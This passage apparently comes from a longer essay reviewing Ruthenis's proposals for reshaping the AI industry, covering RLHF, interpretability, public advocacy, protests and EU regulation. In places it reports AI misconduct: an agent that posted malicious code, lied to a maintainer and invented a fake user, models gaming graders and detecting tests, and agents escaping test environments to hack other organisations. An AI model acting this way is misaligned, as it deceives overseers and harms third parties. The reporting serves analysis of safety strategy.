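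To get there, Olah had to make this work count towards a career in a field that mainly rewarded benchmark records, so he founded *Distill*, an academic journal for visualisations and unusually clear explanations. It had enough of the usual features of a journal for other researchers to cite it and take it seriously. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he described the aim as reducing "research debt". He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to trace the workings of complicated systems. By May 2022, however, Ruthenis described *Distill* as on hiatus and possibly a failure, so starting a journal had not been enough to change how the field gives credit.

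In *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, Logan Riggs took up a commenter's suggestion to pay the world's thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers couldn't refute. Riggs expected the paid researchers to fail, and intended this to make them more willing to tell others that the problem is real and unsolved.

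The main difficulty is deciding what counts as working on the problem. One commenter expected a thousand researchers to produce a thousand reasons why they had solved it, without understanding what was supposed to be hard. Another imagined a participant arguing that nobody could prove the proposal wouldn't work, and a judge replying that nobody could prove it would. Ruthenis shared the worry that people would solve a trivial version of the problem and dispute the verdict.

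Commenters suggested setting a narrower problem, or appointing judges who would discuss ideas with participants throughout and make a final decision by majority vote. Both changes would make the contest fairer. But a sceptic can still fail at a narrow problem and conclude that it doesn't matter, or think the judges are worried about cases that will never arise.

Failing to solve alignment in three months is also weak evidence that it is extremely hard. Many research problems take longer than that, including ones that people later solve without much trouble, so the researchers would likely fail even if alignment were only fairly hard. Any change of mind would have to come from the experience of working on the problem. A commenter suggested a smaller version with the 50 most influential researchers, which may change more minds than the full thousand because the organisers could talk to each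 participant regularly. It would also be less likely to provoke companies, whose managers would not welcome losing their best staff for three months.

Ruthenis thought something like Riggs's plan was worth trying and was unsure how to judge Olah's. Ruthenis also made a more general proposal, to search directly for a fact that already met all three conditions, perhaps by studying episodes such as the replication crisis in psychology, when many published findings failed to hold up and standards changed. Ruthenis suspected that this idea was "overly clever in a very stupid way" and would not work, and did not offer a candidate fact. The replication crisis is not an encouraging model, because psychologists changed their standards after visible failures and Ruthenis hoped to change the AI industry before one.

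### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes close to what Ruthenis was looking for. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI developed RLHF as a step towards alignment, and companies adopted it widely because it made models more useful.

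*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano recalled that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in the deeper problems with it. A working version let researchers study those problems and gave them tools for more ambitious methods such as debate. He made what he called a wild guess that his part in this and in early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

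A critic in the comments thought Christiano had greatly underestimated how much RLHF sped up AI development. The critic credited RLHF with most of the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and estimated that the chatbot had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and open to everyone, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect to RLHF. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had sped up AI development by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen.

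These are guesses, and they differ largely over how much money matters, but they weaken the argument that a small field's contribution to capabilities must be negligible. If one product can have such a large effect, how much safety researchers accelerate AI depends less on their number than on whether they happen to remove an obstacle to sales.

Adoption has not solved the alignment problem either. Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" and people are powerless to stop them. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called RLHF a temporary band-aid. RLHF rewards a model for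 a high score rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading.

Christiano's example was a test the UK AI Security Institute had run earlier in the year. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it lied about what it had done and invented a fake user to vouch for it. The test is good evidence that current training does not reliably prevent deception. It doesn't show that human feedback caused the deception, since nobody compared the agent with one trained differently.

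Better grading may not be enough to fix this. Christiano said in a lecture that models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). According to Patel's summary of his views (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he thinks better graders and fixes for gaming will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

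In 2023, Christiano already expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble because people find it hard to judge the consequences of a model's actions. That difficulty is a problem for Ruthenis's proposal, since companies will readily pay to remove faults that customers can see but have less reason to look for faults that a model hides. An easily measured target attracts researchers, but a capable model can also game it.

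### Mechanistic interpretability

Ruthenis's leading candidate for safety research that would attract the industry was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. It could in principle reveal faults that don't show in a model's answers. Ruthenis also thought the field could absorb many newcomers, because much of the work is understanding individual circuits, small groups of connected parts that perform a function. That takes time more than exceptional talent, and different people can study different circuits at the same time.

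Olah accepted that interpretability research would probably speed up capabilities, but argued that any large speedup would also bring a benefit. If understanding a model turns out to be the best way to improve it, AI will advance faster, but researchers will also start designing systems deliberately instead of by trial and error. If automated search produces better models, interpretability will do little to accelerate AI and can still help people find faults.

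In the debate after ChatGPT's release, the defender of the stricter rule could not name a leading model whose accuracy came from interpretability. Christiano expected larger side effects from work that really explained what models were doing. Another participant cited a December 2022 paper as an early sign that interpretability could inspire better designs.

Interpretability has since gained the support of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He calls working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance" and credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts, after decades when most people thought it impossible. This is progress towards Olah's goal, because the head of a leading company now treats ignorance of its own models as a serious problem. But Amodei's reasons are largely about safety, so his support is not evidence that interpretability pays for itself.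 Companies that don't share his concern have much less reason to invest in it than they had to adopt RLHF.

Interpretability may also work only for a limited time. Olah expected models to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because their concepts would become clearer, and then harder again as they began using concepts unfamiliar to people. If he is right, interpretability will be most useful before AI far surpasses human ability, and companies would need to adopt it by then.

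## Appealing to the public and governments, and the methods ruled out

Ruthenis also considered "outsiders", the public and governments, who can change the conditions under which AI companies work. *Reshaping the AI Industry* lists ten outcomes that would help, and they fall into four groups:

- laws that regulate AI development, or that make major laboratories spend part of their budgets on safety
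- control of computing power, through government oversight of its large-scale use, cloud companies that supply vast amounts only with a safety committee's approval, and limits on the supply of GPUs
- less open publication, and political conditions that let researchers work behind closed doors for long periods
- pressure, from a public more worried about very large models, from celebrities and billionaires, from social or political campaigns aimed at laboratories, and from investors who pull out of the industry

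### Why this was Plan B

Ruthenis compared appealing to the public and governments to putting out a flame with a flamethrower. A campaign for a policy may lead a government to do the opposite, or to adopt a version that achieves nothing. Ruthenis cited the world's handling of COVID-19 as an example but named no particular decision. Lobbying for AI laws would probably produce badly aimed bans full of loopholes and use up the campaigners' political capital. A safety committee is useless if its members approve everything. An angry public may turn on the people who stirred it up.

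Ruthenis therefore advised campaigners to start from the effect they want and work backwards to an action that would cause it, allowing for how badly institutions work. They could learn from what happened to nuclear energy and human cloning, and treat cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, as an example of what to avoid. This advice is difficult to follow, because campaigners can't easily tell which methods work if a campaign's visible success is a poor guide to its real effect.

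The other problem was that any success would make laws or public opinion less favorable to AI researchers and laboratories, who would then be less willing to listen to friendly appeals. Ruthenis kept appeals to the public and governments as "an obvious Plan B" in case cooperation failed. But laws take years to pass, so anyone who waits for cooperation to fail may start too late.

One advantage of appealing to outsiders was that most of them knew little about AI risk, so by Ruthenis's rule about persuasion they should be easier to convince than experts.

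### Vague concern as a goal

Ruthenis thought the best use of appeals to the public and governments might be to change "diffuse factors", a term from Pragmatic AI Safety for background conditions that don't reduce risk directly but help other measures succeed. For example, a vaguely worried public gives politicians a reason to regulate and laboratories a reason to fund safety research. Such benefits are hard to measure, however, and Ruthenis otherwise preferred campaigns with a clear test of success.

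The public has since become worried about AI without much help from the safety movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Transformer argues that ordinary worries about jobs or surveillance may be what gets extinction risk onto the agenda, though safety advocates have long feared that such worries would push it off.

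This concern is growing but still shallow. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) notes that the share of people telling the pollster YouGov that AI would harm society rose from 34% to 47% between December 2024 and June 2025. Yet when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% said AI.

Concern also doesn't reliably lead to action. A professional policy advocate, commenting on Segerie's post, described a randomised trial by Social Change Lab in which about 3,500 people each read about one of several possible harms from AI. Job loss is the harm people raise first, but reading about it was among the least effective ways to make them willing to act. Extinction resonated least, and reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. The trial also found that anger predicted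 action while anxiety did not, so if these results hold up, the vague unease Ruthenis hoped to spread may do little until people have something specific to be angry about.

### trevor's objection

A commenter on *Reshaping the AI Industry* called trevor thought Ruthenis underestimated governments. Trevor recommended that anyone who thinks the AI industry is easy to influence read John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, Joseph Nye's *Soft Power*, and any book on the military uses of AI. Trevor said Mearsheimer explains why states keep doing dangerous things such as gain-of-function research, and Nye explains why they care so much about controlling the media.

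When another commenter asked how this applied to AI safety, trevor gave no detailed answer, but the implication is fairly clear. A state that expects AI to decide wars will not judge a proposed slowdown only by its effect on safety. It may, for example, support restricting the supply of GPUs to its rivals but not to its own laboratories. That would technically satisfy one of Ruthenis's ten outcomes, but it could intensify the race.

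trevor also advised against even trying to formulate AI policy without first meeting many people with experience of it. Amateurs waste time reinventing existing ideas, and at worst they attract the attention of "extremely wealthy, powerful, and vicious people". It was better to have experienced people one knows personally evaluate a proposal than to show it to as many strangers as possible. The advice to consult experts is sound. Keeping proposals within a trusted circle is more questionable, because the circle may share the same blind spots, and aog had argued in the same thread that people with drastic plans should publish them precisely so that others could find the faults.

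### Methods ruled out

Ruthenis rejected the idea that the high stakes justify any method, and ruled out a class of "radioactive" plans, of which lying and manipulation are the mildest. Persuading people is not unethical in itself, but it does not excuse bad arguments or deception.

Ruthenis's test for such plans comes from Shannon's maxim in cryptography, that a cipher's designer should assume the enemy knows how it works. Ruthenis asked campaigners to imagine that their plan, and everything that led to it, became common knowledge. If the plan would then fail and destroy the movement's credibility and its other plans, they should drop it.

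Ruthenis's main argument was that a group considering deception should judge it as a policy for the whole movement, because many people may reason the same way. Even if the group is confident that its own deception will work, it should compare a policy under which some groups take such gambles with one under which nobody does and each success helps the next. Suppose ten groups each have a deceptive plan with a 90% chance of staying secret. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one comes out is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the scandal would damage all ten groups and everyone who had been honest. Ruthenis called such deception a defection against society and against every other effort to reduce the risk.

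The test is useful but incomplete, because a harmful method can pass it. A smear against an unpopular company, for example, might do no damage to the people behind it even if everyone learned about it. The test does allow for legitimate private work, since few people would be scandalised to learn that a campaigner had shown a draft bill to an adviser before publishing it.

Omissions are harder to judge. Segerie describes how about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, made a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risk, because the organisations feared that officials who disagreed about one would ignore the rest. Segerie's think tank, CeSIA, hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks. Nobody had lied, but officials who later learned what the other groups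 had left out might well trust them less. Segerie also regrets that CeSIA removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional.

LessWrong had a mild taboo against full-scale activism, which Ruthenis attributed partly to a healthy fear of radioactive plans and partly to a habit of applying the forum's strict norms of argument to dealings with the outside world. Ruthenis left open whether the community should relax its standards somewhat, given how little time might remain. Ruthenis was tempted to say yes, but doing so could be a slippery slope, and even admitting the possibility might weaken the norm. Ruthenis considered whether people could keep calling out questionable behaviour even while agreeing that it was right. That would at least keep such behaviour visible, though people who regularly excuse something tend to stop objecting to it.

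Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked Ruthenis to change the headline example in the post's section on forbidden plans, in case someone quoted it out of context. Ruthenis had already been worried about this, and more so about other examples in the section. He edited all of them but kept the rule against such plans.

### The reversal of 2025

In February 2025 Ruthenis published *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, which made the former Plan B the priority. Until then, advocates had concentrated on machine-learning researchers, US policymakers and people who follow AI online. Ruthenis thought this work had been valuable but that trying to persuade these groups further had almost no value.

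Ruthenis thought that researchers who cared about the question had already made up their minds, and that more alarming papers would not change them. In Ruthenis's view, Elon Musk and Vice President JD Vance ran the relevant parts of the US government and would suppress any concern among lower officials. Musk supposedly thought he had the solution to alignment, while Vance supposedly thought AI safety was about "wokeness". People online had made AI part of existing quarrels, such as America against China.

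The general public was far larger and had mostly not thought about the subject. Many people believed that programmers write an AI system's behaviour line by line and fully understand it. They were also unlikely to trust companies that promised to be careful. Polls showed concern in both parties once the danger was pointed out to people. The recent alarm about an asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 suggested that the public could take a small chance of catastrophe seriously. Enough public concern would give politicians a reason to act.

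Ruthenis had no detailed plan for reaching these people, but suggested comedians, newspapers and podcasts with a broad audience. Another idea was to ask who would control a superintelligence if anyone could, since few people trust governments, corporations or billionaires with that much power. Someone might also run for president in 2028 to force the other candidates to discuss AI.

Ruthenis still held the 2022 theory that persuasion works best on people new to a subject, but had reassessed who was still new to AI risk. Ruthenis didn't explain why a frightened public would now produce good laws instead of the badly aimed bans that the earlier post had predicted.

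Several commenters disputed the claim that the old audiences were exhausted. One said that machine-learning researchers revise their views all the time. The commenter argued that existing demonstrations of misalignment differ in important ways from the feared cases, so a sceptic can reasonably wait for better ones, which should come from systems closer to the dangerous kind. The commenter thought it would be very bad to stop gathering such evidence. This is a strong reply, because an open-minded person can still find a weak demonstration unconvincing. The claim about Washington was soon out of date, since Musk left the government about three months later.

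Others thought online work reached further than Ruthenis did. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about such risks, pointed to interviews and posts with millions of views, and to the journalists who read them. The group's research suggested that a leading AI professor speaking on a trusted channel works best. CeSIA's founder reported working with nine French YouTubers and said one of their videos passed 3.5 million views in a month. That might be almost a tenth of French YouTube users, although the figure includes repeat views and viewers abroad.

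One commenter warned that the public already had views about AI. Many people had managers who pushed AI tools on them and blamed them when the tools failed. Their dislike of AI might help a campaign, but anyone who told them that AI was improving fast sounded like those managers.

### Whether small protests grow

Ruthenis ruled out protests as a way of reaching the public. The campaign group PauseAI was already holding them, and Ruthenis feared that many people would first hear of AI risk as a cause taken up by "those crazy fringe protestors" and be harder to persuade afterwards.

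The argument rests on a simple model of how protests spread. Some people will protest alone, and others will join only when they see enough people there already. Let *F*(*x*) be the number who are willing to attend after seeing *x* people at the last protest. The first protest draws *F*(0) people, the next draws *F*(*F*(0)), and attendance stops growing when

*F*(*x*) = *x*

If 30 people come to a first protest unprompted and another 20 are willing to join a group of 30, the second protest will have 50 people, but if everyone else is waiting for a crowd of 100, it will still have only 30. Ruthenis thought hardly anyone knew enough about AI risk to join a protest, and that campaigners should therefore raise awareness first.

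A PauseAI organiser replied that small protests are the only way to get big ones and that the fear of a backlash had no basis. The organiser also said that attendance in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40 people, though PauseAI now had more locations. In the model, the San Francisco protests are stuck at that size. Another commenter recalled that protests against US internet legislation and against a railway station in Stuttgart were large almost from the start. The commenter doubted that a movement that fails to grow for many months will start growing later.

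Others answered that Stuttgart had a long tradition of environmental protest to draw on. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany had mass protests because an anti-nuclear movement already existed, while countries without one had almost none. On this view, a small group is valuable because it can organise people after a shock, even if it never grows by itself. The model leaves this out because it treats *F* as fixed between protests.

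Neither side had good data. The organiser admitted that historical cases have too many uncontrolled variables to establish causes, and Ruthenis offered no evidence of a backlash. A PauseAI volunteer then reported that a quarter to a half of the people they met while handing out flyers were open to the argument about extinction, and most of the rest did not actively disagree. Ruthenis welcomed this as the sort of information that had been missing. The evidence is informal, but it comes from members of the public.

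### Policymakers or the public

MIRI turned to the public and governments in 2023. Its new top priority was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not go that far, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop development later. Its public communication was meant to support this aim.

MIRI had grown even less hopeful about technical solutions, and the public and policymakers had turned out more receptive than it expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide halt was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than the alternatives.

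Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented. She thought MIRI's strength was research and expected more from influencing decision-makers in laboratories than from regulation in the next one to three years. She saw a greater need for technical arguments that would convince regulators and government scientists. MIRI never gave up on policymakers, whereas Ruthenis did in 2025.

In a July 2026 post, Segerie disputes Ruthenis's verdict on policymakers. Segerie argues that the main obstacle to AI safety is a lack of political will, and that the people to convince are the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers, along with the advisers and journalists around them. Segerie estimates that most of these policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If so, they are a promising audience by Ruthenis's own rule. Segerie declares an interest, since CeSIA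 does this kind of work, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

Some of the supporting figures are more reliable than others. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. One advocate estimates that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Segerie also counted a single mention of "takeover" in 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation. A commenter had an AI model read the submissions for meaning, and it found that 108 (7%) raised concerns such as loss of control. Segerie accepted that the original search was too narrow but maintained that fewer than 1% of submissions described an explicitly existential threat.

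In the United States, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from "a handful" in early 2023. This is evidence against Ruthenis's claim that talking to lower-level politicians was useless. Segerie adds that the number doubles roughly every 5.5 months, but that can't have been true for the whole period. At that rate, the three doublings from five to 40 would have taken about a year and a half, and they took more than three years.

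British lawmakers also seem persuadable. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 of them in little more than a year, and that 112 backed its campaign on superintelligence and extinction risk. Lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more sympathetic than average, and supporting a campaign is a smaller commitment than voting for a law. Still, this is a far better result than one would expect if they had already made up their minds.

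Segerie thinks single meetings achieve almost nothing. In one well-known line of research, ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of the average framing effect that Harris cites. Policymakers therefore need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. Ruthenis worried that a failed first attempt would spoil the next one, whereas Segerie expects the first attempt to fail and plans for more.

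A reader objected that politicians depend on voters, so the public and policymakers are not separate audiences. Segerie agreed that public opinion matters but said it influenced policy slowly and loosely. CeSIA had helped produce a French video on superintelligence that drew 5 million views, but CeSIA's concrete policy successes came after face-to-face conversations. Public pressure may matter more when a law threatens a powerful industry and a politician needs votes to resist that industry.

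Some critics still fear that these appeals will backfire. According to *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, people who warned that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories, and are now spreading the same belief among Western governments. Ngo has made a similar argument about campaigns that raise awareness without concrete proposals. Segerie replies that advocates now have many concrete requests ready, such as support for enforcing the EU's AI rules. That reduces the danger, but a government can still believe that AI is supremely powerful and ignore the requests.

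### Regulation and secrecy in 2026

The first of the ten outcomes, regulation of AI development, has partly come about, though nothing suggests that the post contributed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, a year before the post. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can also demand technical documents and order companies to correct problems, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

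These are substantial powers, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before they took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The first test came from incidents that summer in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's case from a company blog post.

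In October the Commission asked both companies for information. By early December it was assessing their replies and preparing formal investigations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). However, the Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. In October, lawyers were already disputing whether the Act applies to such testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If it does not, the law has the kind of loophole Ruthenis predicted, and the loophole covers the stage when a laboratory first runs its most capable models.

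Greater secrecy would be less clearly beneficial. Ruthenis wanted less open publication because anyone can build on published results, but secrecy can also hide evidence of danger. Companies already seldom report incidents, according to Segerie, and there is little confirmed public information about why their models appear to behave well. If a company found that AI was greatly speeding up its own research, it might withhold the details so that rivals could not copy its methods. The public and outside researchers would then lack evidence they need to judge how fast the danger was growing. Ruthenis's list includes both closed research and stronger oversight, which are compatible only if regulators or evaluators can see what the companies withhold from everyone else.
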